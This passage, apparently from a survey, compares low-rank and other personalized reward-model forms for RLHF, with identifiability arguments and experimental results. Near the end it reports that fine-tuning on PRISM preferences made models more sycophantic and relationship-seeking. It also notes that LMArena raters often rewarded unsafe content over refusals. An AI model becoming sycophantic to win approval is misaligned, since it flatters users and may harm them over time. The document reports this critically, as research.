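Even the direction of a total reward can be hard to determine. Eldagla and colleagues divided the 941 raters into two halves and fitted RBD to each. The two population directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the choices about equally well. This would happen if the directions differed mostly in ways that real responses rarely vary. The total reward is therefore better understood as a set of predictions for realistic responses than as a particular list of 4,096 numbers.

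### Simplex weights and signed weights

Eldagla and colleagues write that removing the simplex constraint loses identifiability, meaning that the components are no longer unique. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) defines an identifiable factorization as one that is unique except for the order and scale of its components. The simplex constraint rules out most choices of R, but it isn't enough to make the components unique.

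We can see this by drawing each reward function as a point. With simplex weights, each rater lies on the line segment between two components, or inside the triangle formed by three. Many segments or triangles can contain the same raters. For example, suppose one rater has weights (0.3, 0.7) on detail and warmth, and another has (0.6, 0.4). If we stretch the segment by changing the components to 1.5 × detail − 0.5 × warmth and 1.5 × warmth − 0.5 × detail, weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.45) give exactly the same two reward functions. Nothing in LoRe's published objective prevents this stretching, so its components aren't unique either.

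We need a further rule to get a unique answer. One such rule is separability, which requires each component to coincide with a data point. Here, every component would need a rater like Ruth, who cares about that component alone. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2024) calls this a strong assumption that may not hold in practice. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes another rule, which is to choose the smallest simplex that contains all the points. This gives a unique answer only if the points are spread widely enough inside the simplex.

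Signed weights can describe opposite tastes with fewer components than non-negative weights. A single component v with a signed weight gives every positive or negative multiple of v, while non-negative weights need both v and −v to do the same. LoRe's weights are non-negative and must sum to one, so with these two components a rater's reward is (w₁ − w₂)v, which lies between −v and v. To represent stronger preferences, LoRe has to learn larger components.

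With simplex weights, K + 1 components are enough to describe any finite group of raters whose reward functions have rank K, because a large enough simplex with K + 1 corners contains all of those functions. Ruth, Sam and Tom have reward functions of rank two, so three components are enough to describe them. The extra component also lets simplex weights express differences in strength. With only one component, every rater's weight is exactly 1, so all raters have the same reward function.

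*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes the weights of both LoRe and PReF as simplex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, but PReF's weights can take any value. Whether allowing negative weights is useful depends on whether some raters dislike what others like.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated raters, each with positive weights on a few of ten concepts and negative weights on a few others. For each of 60 prompts, a language model wrote 20 responses, one strong and one weak in each concept, and all the raters judged responses from this pool. If each rater had judged responses written for them alone, one shared direction could have predicted the choices by detecting that a response was written for its rater. The simulation left out pairs that a rater was nearly indifferent between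 and added no random errors, so a perfect model could reach 100% accuracy. The test prompts did not appear in training.

Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with RBD using LoRe's released code, after correcting the formatting fault in its data preparation. With one component, LoRe predicted 51% of the held-out choices and RBD predicted 89%. With two, LoRe also reached 89%, and the remaining 0.2-point gap was smaller than the variation between runs. This is what we would expect from the argument about v and −v. RBD's accuracy levelled off by K = 4.

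One component does surprisingly well for 60 raters with tastes over ten concepts. This suggests that these raters differ mostly in which end of a single scale they prefer, which is the best possible case for signed weights. The concepts overlapped considerably. Eldagla and colleagues picked the ten from a set of twelve whose effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they cover, was only 5.2.

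A model could predict choices well without recovering each rater's taste. Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether a rater's fitted direction was closer to that rater's true direction than to anyone else's. Across 12 paired runs, RBD did better than LoRe on this check by an average of 16 percentage points, but still matched about half of the raters to the wrong person.

### Counting raters or counting comparisons

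LoRe gives each rater equal influence, while PReF and RBD give each comparison equal influence. Suppose Ruth makes 30 comparisons between responses like A and B, and Tom makes 270. Ruth would choose A 73% of the time and Tom 22%. A single reward function fitted to both raters would predict that A is chosen about 48% of the time if each rater counts equally, but about 27% if each comparison does, which is close to Tom's rate because he made most of the comparisons.

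Personal weights reduce this effect. If the components are fixed and there is no penalty, a rater's own weights are the same whether we count comparisons equally or raters equally, because multiplying all of Ruth's losses by a constant doesn't move their minimum. The choice does affect what raters share, namely the components and, in RBD, the population reward. When there are too few components to suit everyone, counting comparisons equally favours components that suit the most active raters. Counting raters equally gives people who answered few comparisons as much influence on the components as anyone else, but it also gives the noise in their answers more influence.

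RBD applies the same penalty to every rater's deviation from the population's weights, but a rater with 200 comparisons contributes 20 times as much to the loss as a rater with ten. The more active rater's weights can therefore move further from the population's, which is sensible because there is more evidence for them. If we averaged the loss within each rater, as LoRe does, and kept the same penalty, one rater's ten answers would count as much against the penalty as another's 200.

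Bose and colleagues call their objective maximum likelihood, but this is strictly true only when all raters make the same number of comparisons. That was the case in two of their three experiments, so maximizing the true likelihood would have given the same components there. They used 45 comparisons from each seen rater in PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated raters, and either 100 or 150 from each in a dataset of people judging summaries of Reddit posts.

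## What other forms can the shared structure take?

LoRe, PReF and RBD all give rater i the reward wᵢ · φ(x, y). Other models share something else, such as a set of ideal responses or a matrix inside a neural network. Some of these are also weighted sums, written differently. A model is a weighted sum if its reward is a sum of functions common to all raters, in which only the multipliers differ between raters.

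### Personal heads on a shared network

Barreto and colleagues give each rater a personal head (the final layer of a reward model) with K signed weights, on top of a shared network. This is exactly the weighted sum. LoRe learns a linear map on a frozen embedding, but Barreto and colleagues train the network itself (Gemma 1.1, with two billion parameters).

One of their experiments shows why it matters how the shared part is learned. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. They tested predictions for 500 unseen raters after ten comparisons from each. The full model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. In another version, they trained the network without data on which rater made each comparison, and fitted personal heads only afterwards. These heads predicted no better than a single reward for everyone.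 A likely reason is that a network trained on pooled answers gains little from representing features on which raters' opinions cancel out, as Ruth's and Tom's do on detail, so it drops them and personal weights can't restore them.

Barreto and colleagues also tried learning a small nonlinear network together with the personal weights. The network did poorly, probably because it had too many parameters for ten comparisons. However, they kept the language model frozen in this version, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. The simulated raters also chose according to a weighted sum, which favours a model of that form.

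### Mixtures of ideal points

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe two models. The first, PAL-A, extends the ideal-point models of the second section. A shared network f maps each prompt and response to a point in a space where distance represents how different responses seem to people. There are K prototype ideal points p₁, …, p_K, and each rater's own ideal point is a mixture of them with simplex weights:

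rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵢ)‖², where aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K.

Raters share f and the prototypes, and each has K personal weights. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation a lower score is better.)

If f is linear, this is a weighted sum. For any point u and simplex weights wₖ,

Σ wₖ‖u − qₖ‖² = ‖u − Σ wₖqₖ‖² + a constant that doesn't depend on u.

With u = f(x, y) and qₖ = f(pₖ), averaging the prototypes' ideal points therefore gives the same choices as averaging their rewards. The K components are the curved functions −‖f(x, y) − f(pₖ)‖². LoRe's components are linear in the embedding, so they can represent a preference for an ideal amount of something only if the embedding already contains a suitable curved feature.

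When f is nonlinear, averaging the prototypes' ideals, as PAL-A does, can produce different preferences from averaging their rewards. Suppose responses to a political question have a lean t between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and f(t) = (t, t²), where the second number measures how partisan the response is. One prototype has its ideal at −1 and the other at 1. In PAL-A, a rater with half her weight on each has an ideal of 0, so she likes neutral responses best. If we average the two prototypes' rewards instead, a neutral response scores −2, the same as either extreme. The highest score is −1.75, at leans of about ±0.71, so the averaged reward favours moderately partisan responses from either side over neutral ones.

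The rewards of the left-wing, right-wing and centrist raters have rank three, although the model has only two prototypes. If f outputs d numbers, expanding the squared distance as in the second section gives d components with personal multipliers and one that counts equally for everyone. The rank is therefore at most d + 1, however many prototypes there are. The K weights only determine which sets of multipliers a rater can have.

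### Directions that depend on the prompt

In PAL-A, a rater's ideal point is the same for every prompt. The second model, PAL-B, replaces it with a direction that depends on the prompt:

rᵢ(x, y) = f(y) · zᵢ(x), where zᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁g₁(x) + … + wᵢ_K g_K(x).

Here f represents the response alone, and each gₖ turns the prompt into a prototype direction. For a question about a bereavement, the direction might favour warmth, and for a programming question it might favour detail. Multiplying out the product gives

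rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ [f(y) · gₖ(x)],

so PAL-B is a weighted sum whose components are φₖ(x, y) = f(y) · gₖ(x). The prompt affects the components, but each rater's weights stay the same. Any weighted sum with sufficiently flexible components can do this too. Like LoRe, PAL-B uses simplex weights.

PAL-B also limits how strong a predicted preference can be. Both f(y) and gₖ(x) have length one, so each component score lies between −1 and 1 and two rewards differ by at most 2. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, no choice could have a predicted probability above 88%. Chen and colleagues allow other formulas for turning reward differences into probabilities, and multiplying the difference by a constant before applying σ would remove the limit.

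Chen and colleagues compared PAL-A and PAL-B on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated images. Using the same pretrained image embeddings, PAL-A correctly predicted 69.3% of the choices by raters seen in training, and PAL-B 71.1%. These results are probably weak evidence about personal tastes, because PAL outperformed earlier models on this dataset even with K = 1, when everyone has the same reward function. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little lasting disagreement, since strict instructions can make raters apply the same criteria and a few people supplied much of the data.

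### Weights computed from attributes

A model could also work out a rater's weights from what is already known about her, such as her age, education or answers to a survey. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = vᵢᵀ Θ e(x, y),

where vᵢ lists the rater's attributes, e(x, y) is the embedding, and the matrix Θ has a row for each attribute and a column for each number in the embedding. If Θ has rank K, it factors into UA, where U has K columns and A has K rows. The reward is then

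rᵢ(x, y) = (Uᵀvᵢ) · (A e(x, y)).

Like LoRe, this is a weighted sum of linear components, but it computes each rater's weights as Uᵀvᵢ instead of fitting them separately. With 20 attributes, an embedding of 4,096 numbers and K = 5, the factors contain 20,580 numbers, compared with 81,920 for an unrestricted Θ.

Lee and colleagues use the example question "What is a star?" A scientifically minded adult may want to read about plasma and gravity, but a five-year-old may prefer to hear that a star is a giant glowing ball in the sky. If the model has learned how age affects this preference, it can serve a new child who has made no comparisons. But two people with the same attributes always get the same reward function. If Ruth and Tom are both 40-year-old teachers and the model has no other information about them, it has to treat their disagreement about detail as noise. Adding a personal deviation,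 as RBD does, would solve this but would again require comparisons from each person.

Several familiar models are special cases. If every rater has the single attribute 1, they all share one reward function. If the attributes only indicate which of several types a rater belongs to, each row of Θ is the reward function of one type. Giving every rater a separate attribute brings back freely fitted personal weights. A Θ of rank one covers the reliability multipliers from the first section, provided reliability is a linear function of the attributes. The survey by Liu and colleagues also mentions models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt, since someone may judge one kind of question carefully and another carelessly.

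Because the reward is linear in the attributes, the average reward in a population equals the reward of a person with the population's average attributes. A developer whose raters were mostly college students could therefore look for the best single answer for preschool children by substituting the children's average attributes into the reward function. This works only if the effect of age is the same outside the range of ages in the data. The theory also requires the raters' attributes to vary in every direction, so the developer could not estimate the effect of age if every rater were 20 years old.

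### Shared low-rank adapters

In all these models, people's differences enter through a short list of numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, instead give each rater a slightly different neural network. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large network. LoRA freezes a parameter matrix Θ₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In their version, rater i's matrix is

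Θᵢ = Θ₀ + BWᵢ,

where all raters share B, which has k columns, and each rater has a personal Wᵢ with k rows.

If Θ₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and k = 8, a full copy for each rater has 16.8 million numbers, and an ordinary LoRA adapter for each rater has 65,536. Sharing B halves the adapter to 32,768 numbers per rater, still far more than the eight weights per rater in a sum of eight components.

The model is low rank in the following sense. If we place all the raters' changes side by side, we get [BW₁, …, BW_N] = B[W₁, …, W_N], a matrix of rank at most k. This restricts the parameters, but it doesn't restrict the rewards in the same way. Suppose the network simply multiplies the embedding e by Θᵢ and then takes a weighted sum of the result, using a fixed vector u. The reward is

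rᵢ = uᵀΘ₀e + (uᵀB)(Wᵢe).

With k = 1, uᵀB is a single number and Wᵢ is a row of 4,096 numbers that can differ for every rater. Ruth's row could pick out detail, Sam's warmth, and a fourth rater's humour, all with the same B. The stacked parameter changes have rank one, but the rank of the rewards can grow with the number of raters, up to the length of the embedding.

The result depends on which matrix the raters share. If they shared the matrix that multiplies the embedding and each had a personal matrix for the output, the same small network would give a weighted sum of k components, plus a term common to everyone.

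In a deeper network, sharing B means that raters' changes to a layer's output all lie in the same k directions, but each Wᵢ determines which inputs cause those changes. Later layers then transform the result nonlinearly. If the entries of Wᵢ are small, a first-order approximation to the reward is

rᵢ(x, y) ≈ r₀(x, y) + Σⱼₗ (Wᵢ)ⱼₗ ψⱼₗ(x, y),

where r₀ is the reward before adaptation and each ψⱼₗ is the rate at which the reward changes with one entry of Wᵢ, measured at Wᵢ = 0. This is a weighted sum too, but in the example above it has 32,768 personal weights. The adapter can therefore describe tastes that eight components would miss, but it needs some other restriction, such as a penalty, to keep it from fitting the noise in a rater's few answers.

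### Mixtures of choice probabilities

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, mix the probabilities of choices instead of the rewards. Their model has K reward heads and a network called a router, which reads the prompt and gives each head a weight πₖ(x):

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

The router's weights are simplex weights. In the first stage of training, everything is shared and the model doesn't know who made which comparison.

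Making the weights in an ordinary weighted sum depend on the prompt would add little if the dependence were the same for everyone, because the components already take the prompt as input and could absorb it. Mixing probabilities, however, allows preferences that no single reward function can produce. Suppose three equally weighted heads score A, B and C. The first gives them 6, 3 and 0, the second gives them 0, 6 and 3, and the third gives them 3, 0 and 6. The mixture then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.64. To match these preferences, a single reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

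Such a cycle is plausible for a population with three camps, but less so for one person. With such a cycle, a model that only predicts choices between pairs also doesn't identify which of the three responses is best.

The second stage adds personal information. Shen and colleagues give the router some context c, such as a user's instructions, demographic details or interaction history, and train it on a limited number of comparisons that include this context. After each comparison, they calculate new target weights by the rule

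new weight of head k ∝ old weight × exp(−lossₖ / τ),

where lossₖ is head k's Bradley–Terry loss on the comparison, and τ controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose two heads have Ruth's and Sam's reward functions and start with equal weights. If someone chooses A over B, Ruth's head gave this a probability of 0.73 and Sam's 0.38. With τ = 1, the target weight of Ruth's head rises to 0.66, exactly as Bayes' theorem would give. The router then learns to predict such targets from the prompt and context, so it can also assign weights to a new user who provides context but no comparisons.

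Shen and colleagues describe the heads as the reward functions of subpopulations, but in two of their three training datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, the differences in preference came from criteria rather than from groups of people. Both datasets rate each response on several qualities. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings for each quality into separate comparisons, left out training pairs on which all the qualities agreed, and mixed the rest together. Success on such data shows that the heads can separate conflicting criteria, but people's tastes may not divide as clearly.

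### A latent code for each rater

Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), drops the weighted sum altogether. As Barreto and colleagues describe it, an encoder turns a rater's earlier comparisons into a latent variable, a short numerical code zᵢ, which then becomes an input to the reward model:

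rᵢ(x, y) = R(x, y, zᵢ).

Raters share the encoder and the reward network R, and only the code is personal. Because R can combine the code with the text in any way, a short code can describe a wide variety of reward functions. For example, suppose each rater has an ideal response length z and the reward is −|length − z|. One number then describes each rater. But if 100 raters have 100 different ideal lengths, a weighted sum needs about 100 components to reproduce all their rewards exactly, because each reward peaks sharply at a different length. With squared distance instead, two components, length and its square, would be enough. Even for the sharp peaks, a few smooth components might be a close enough approximation to predict most choices.

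One drawback of this flexibility is that VPL may not find the code that best fits a new rater's answers, especially if her tastes are unlike those of the raters in the training data. VPL gets her code by running the encoder, which is fast, whereas a weighted sum uses logistic regression to find the weights that best fit her answers. The codes are also harder to interpret than weights, because R can undo any invertible transformation of them, even a nonlinear one, while the ambiguity in a weighted sum is limited to linear mixing.

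Barreto and colleagues compared their weighted sum with VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated language-model responses, reproducing the original test as closely as they could. With 32 components, the weighted sum correctly predicted 61.61% of the held-out choices of raters seen in training, compared with a published 61.49% for VPL. VPL's nonlinear form therefore showed no advantage in this test, though the two results come from different implementations and don't cover unseen raters.

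### The forms side by side

In the table, Δrₖ is the difference between head k's scores for the two responses, and "Rank" refers to the matrix of rewards.

| Form | Reward or choice probability | Shared | Personal | Relation to a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal head | wᵢ · φ(x, y) | Network φ | K signed weights | The same |
| PAL-A | −‖f(x, y) − f(Σₖ wᵢₖpₖ)‖² | Network f and K ideal points | K simplex weights | The same if f is linear; otherwise the rank can exceed K |
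| PAL-B | Σₖ wᵢₖ f(y) · gₖ(x) | Networks f and g₁, …, g_K | K simplex weights | The same, with component scores between −1 and 1 |
| Attribute-dependent weights | vᵢᵀΘe(x, y) | Low-rank matrix Θ | Known attributes vᵢ | The same, but equal attributes give equal weights |
| Shared low-rank adapters | Network with parameters Θ₀ + BWᵢ | Θ₀ and B | Matrix Wᵢ | Rank can exceed k |
| MiCRo | Σₖ πₖ(x, c) σ(Δrₖ) | K reward heads and the router | Context c | Mixes probabilities, so preferences can be cyclic |
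| VPL | R(x, y, zᵢ) | Encoder and network R | Code zᵢ | Rank can exceed the length of the code |

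## Should the components be named in advance or learned?

LoRe, PReF and RBD learn unnamed components. A developer could instead write a list of attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, build a scorer for each, and use comparisons only to fit the weights. This makes fitting easier and defines what each component measures, but the list may leave out something people care about.

### Scorers for named attributes

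Early lists of named components came from datasets such as HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, which rate each response on several qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that turning ratings into comparisons loses information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts the ratings directly. It uses a linear map from the embedding of a frozen reward model with eight billion parameters to 19 attributes, fitted by least squares on eight datasets.

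A small network then uses the prompt to assign the attributes nonnegative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more on prompts that invite dangerous answers than on mathematics prompts. The weights for a given prompt are the same for every rater. To personalize ArmoRM, a developer would have to replace them with weights fitted to each person's comparisons.

Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel this. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute,

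adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity,

and choose λ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This changes what the names mean. "Helpfulness" now refers to helpfulness beyond what length predicts, and on other data the correlation may return.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The model that supplied its embedding scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Nineteen named scores can therefore capture most of what this test requires. But ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and comparisons, so its gain over the embedding model may not come from naming the components. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model can tell one person's taste from another's.

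Go and colleagues' compositional preference models belong to the same tradition. According to *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), researchers doing this work specify features they expect to matter, such as politeness or humour, and then measure whether people prefer them.

Researchers also use named attributes to create simulated raters. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) generates preferences by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's attributes. Such raters would be an easy test for a model that uses the same attributes, because its list would include every attribute behind their preferences.

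### Lists written by a language model

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write the list of components. The model reads pairs of options, gives reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions. For moral dilemmas these included privacy and financial prudence, and for films they included emotional depth and humour. The language model then judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these judgments into scores. A penalized regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores, so the method can score new options without using the language model again.

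In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, and about a third of each group did so without seeing the dimensions. For these people, personal weights on ten named directions predicted left-out choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Random directions are a weak baseline, and Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named directions with the same number of principal components, the directions along which the options' embeddings vary most. The named directions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. This is direct evidence that naming the components in advance doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But neither comparison included a model with one set of weights shared by everyone, so personal weights may not have been necessary. The experiments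 also didn't involve choices between language-model responses.

### Principal components of response differences

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, learn the components from data without naming them in advance. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They compute the principal components of these differences and use each component as a reward function. An embedding with 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 components, of which they keep the 100 with the most variance. To adapt to a new person, they measure each component's Bradley–Terry loss on a few of that person's comparisons and set its weight in proportion to exp(−loss).

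These components depend very little on what people chose. If z is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, swapping the two responses turns z into −z, but the products zzᵀ that determine the components stay the same. Choices affect the components only if we first subtract the average difference, because that average depends on them. The components therefore describe how responses differ, whether or not those differences matter to raters.

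Luo and colleagues argue that a fitted reward direction should roughly line up with a principal component, but their derivation doesn't work. It assumes that the differences average to zero, in which case the penalized Bradley–Terry loss has zero slope when the reward is zero everywhere. Because the loss is convex, that zero reward minimizes it. Any support for the method has to come from experiments.

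Their experiments used categories of test data, such as humour and scientific rigour, in place of users. With five examples per category from RPR and the smaller of two reward models, the principal components reached an average accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a single trained reward function. But 100 random directions reached 84.8% with weights set the same way. Most of the 19-point improvement therefore came from adapting the weights, and about five points came from using principal components. With the larger reward model, principal components reached 93.1%, the better set of random directions 87.5% and the single reward function 84.4%.

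### Sparse features

Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active features. The input is the difference between two responses' embeddings. The network has 32 features, and on average four are active for each pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality it represents. Training doesn't use people's choices. Afterwards, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example that one uses emojis. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects people's choices.

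We can expect the features to be readable because two responses usually differ in only a few ways that a person would mention. Sparsity also restricts mixing features, because replacing two features with their sum and difference would usually make more features active. Principal components have no such restriction, and each can combine many small differences.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

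### What a list can miss

Leaving a component off the list can also make the weights on the listed components misleading. Suppose a developer lists detail but not warmth. Sam cares only about warmth, but in every pair drawn from responses A, B and C, the warmer response is less detailed. If he compares each pair equally often, a model with detail alone gives him a detail weight of about −1.2, as if he disliked detail. He would choose a new response with a detail of 2 and a warmth of 3 over B 88% of the time, but the model predicts 24%.

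Wojtowicz and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the variation between options' embeddings that the named directions capture. Principal components capture the most variation possible for any given number of directions, so the researchers also report each list's coverage as a share of that maximum. Independence is the share of a dimension's variation that the other dimensions can't predict.

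| Options | Named dimensions | Share of all variation | Share of the maximum | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 58% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 47% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6% | 14% | 0.54 |

The list for language-model responses, the case that matters most for RLHF, did worst on every measure. A list with low coverage can still predict well, since much of the variation may be in things nobody cares about. On dilemmas, for example, the named directions covered less of the variation than principal components but predicted choices better.

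Learned features can reveal preferences that a developer would not think to list. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference was against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. They also compared their sparse features with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), a method in which a language model writes principles that explain people's choices. For each of five datasets, they put the top ten features from each method into the same regression. Across the datasets, 34 of the 50 sparse features had a statistically significant effect on choices, compared with 21 of the 50 written principles. But on one dataset about safety, eight written principles had significant effects, compared with four sparse features. The test counts significant effects, so it doesn't show which set would predict an individual's choices better.

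Learned features also have gaps, because they can only describe differences that occur in the data. PRISM collected responses from 21 language models, and the features learned from it mostly concern style, tone and whether the response engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote four responses intended to reflect diverse values, and the learned features mostly concern content. A method can't learn that Sam likes warmth from a dataset in which all the responses are equally warm.

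### Can people read learned components?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls the principal-component rewards highly interpretable. The evidence is that different components did best on different categories. Luo and colleagues found one that predicted 96.4% of choices for humour. That is too high to be luck, because with about 80 examples, the best of 100 components performing at chance would score only around 64%. But the same component was joint best for user-friendliness, so "humour" is not an adequate name for it. Luo and colleagues did not examine the components to find out what each one measures.

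In a better test, Movva and colleagues wrote descriptions for 32 sparse features, 32 principal components and 32 individual embedding dimensions from the same data, then had a language model apply each description to 300 new pairs. A description passed if the model's judgements had a statistically significant correlation with the component's values. On average over seven datasets, 19.6 of the sparse features passed, compared with 12.7 of the embedding dimensions and 4.9 of the principal components.

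However, a feature can pass with a weak correlation. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, about 0.18 is enough, and the average for sparse features was 0.33, so most of a feature's variation can be unrelated to its description. Human explanations give some further support. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of the explanations raters wrote for their choices matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones.

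Even an accurate description can lead people to misread a preference. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. In the examples that Movva and colleagues inspected, the topic had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning. Someone who applied the same penalty to answers about sustainable travel would get the preference wrong.

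People's approval of a readable profile is not good evidence of its accuracy either. In the film experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues let some participants remove inferences they disagreed with, such as a love of action. Participants clearly preferred the resulting profiles to those based on choices alone, but accuracy changed by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same procedure improved accuracy by 4.5 points on moral dilemmas. Letting people change the strength of each inference, for example from "like" to "love", improved accuracy by 2.6 points for films and 2.3 for dilemmas.

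### Names as directions in the embedding

Another way to interpret a learned component is to compare it with directions for known concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence. They used the average difference between the paired responses' embeddings as the concept's direction. They found directions for eleven concepts this way and compared them with RBD's population reward.

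The library's eleven named concepts overlapped heavily, with an effective rank of only 3.48 out of a possible 11. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98. This overlap brings back a milder form of the ambiguity that fixed scorers were supposed to remove. When safety and values are almost the same direction, a few comparisons can show how much a rater cares about the two together, but not how much they care about each.

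The directions also depended on which language model wrote the text. Eldagla and colleagues gave the same prompts to a second model for six of the concepts. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67, ranging from 0.95 for creativity to −0.25 for repetition, where the direction partly reversed. Directions estimated from two halves of one model's text had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so too little text was not the reason. The researchers inspected the repetition texts and found that both models had followed the instructions. Perhaps each model's repetitive responses also differed from its other responses in another way, such as tone.

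RBD's population direction aligned with seven of the eleven concepts more closely than random directions would. But the largest cosine was only 0.08, for confidence, and the alignment with diversity was no longer closer than chance when the second model's text was used to define that concept. These alignments are too small and depend too much on the choice of language model to show which qualities raise the population reward.

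Two directions can also be strongly related despite a low cosine. On Community Alignment, the population direction had a cosine of only 0.05 with the base reward model's direction, yet their scores on held-out comparisons had a correlation of 0.75. Removing the part of the population direction that lay along the base model's direction changed its length by less than 1%, but cut the correlation to 0.08 and accuracy from 70.5% to 66.3%. Real responses evidently vary a lot along the base model's direction, so a small part of the vector can have a large effect on scores. This is another reason to judge a direction by how it scores real responses, as Movva and colleagues do.

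### Hybrid sets

A developer can combine a named list with learned components that catch what the list misses:

rᵢ(x, y) = aᵢ · s(x, y) + bᵢ · ψ(x, y),

where s contains the named scores, ψ contains the learned residual components, and aᵢ and bᵢ are rater i's weights on each. One way to build ψ is to predict the embedding differences from the named scores by regression, then find principal components or sparse features in what remains. A larger penalty on bᵢ makes the model use names where they are sufficient. If the residual weights still improve held-out accuracy, the list is incomplete.

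In Sam's case, a residual component could capture warmth and keep the model from representing him as someone who dislikes detail. This would require comparisons in which the warmer response isn't always the less detailed one.

Movva and colleagues' regression is a small hybrid of this kind, since it combines a named attribute, the difference in word count, with learned features. The residual's scores should be uncorrelated with the named scores on real responses, and not just come from a direction perpendicular to the named ones in the embedding space. In RBD's results on PRISM, the part of the population direction perpendicular to the base model's direction still gave scores that had a correlation of 0.55 with the base model's scores. If both were components, it would again be hard to tell how much weight a rater gives to each.

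Another kind of hybrid learns the components first and names them afterwards. The components could be the axes from RBD, where Eldagla and colleagues apply a varimax rotation to the main directions of raters' deviations. Varimax favours axes with a few large entries over axes with many moderate ones. A language model could then label each axis from examples. The rotation picks out particular axes, but it can't make them meaningful. Where personal deviations don't reliably improve predictions, as in PRISM and Community Alignment, the labels might only describe noise.

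### Who chooses the list

When a developer names the attributes, they decide which differences between people the reward model can represent. If a language model writes the list, its biases affect that choice. When the components are learned, the choice depends on whoever selected the prompts and generated the responses. Their influence is harder to notice because there is no written list of attributes.

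Named attributes let developers deliberately limit personalization. Movva and colleagues gave raters personal weights only on whether a response uses paragraphs or lists, and kept the weights on political and other value-laden features the same for everyone. This still improved the AUC by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per rater. Their features were learned, but the developer needed the labels to decide which to personalize.

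There are good reasons not to personalize everything that people reward. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 participants from the original PRISM study to compare new models. Fine-tuning on PRISM preferences had made the models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking. People liked these traits in short conversations, but the traits may do harm over time. Participants also viewed personalization more favourably when it used preferences they had given explicitly than when it inferred them from demographics or chat history. Named and learned components can both use explicit preferences in the form of comparisons, but only named components let people state or correct a weight directly.

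Named attributes are most attractive when each rater will answer only a few questions and people need to inspect the weights. They still require either ratings for each attribute or many judgements from a language model. Luo and colleagues warn that detailed human ratings are expensive and that a language model's labels can be biased. Principal components and sparse features need only pairs of responses, so a developer can compute them before anyone has chosen between the responses. They suit a new dataset in which nobody yet knows what matters.

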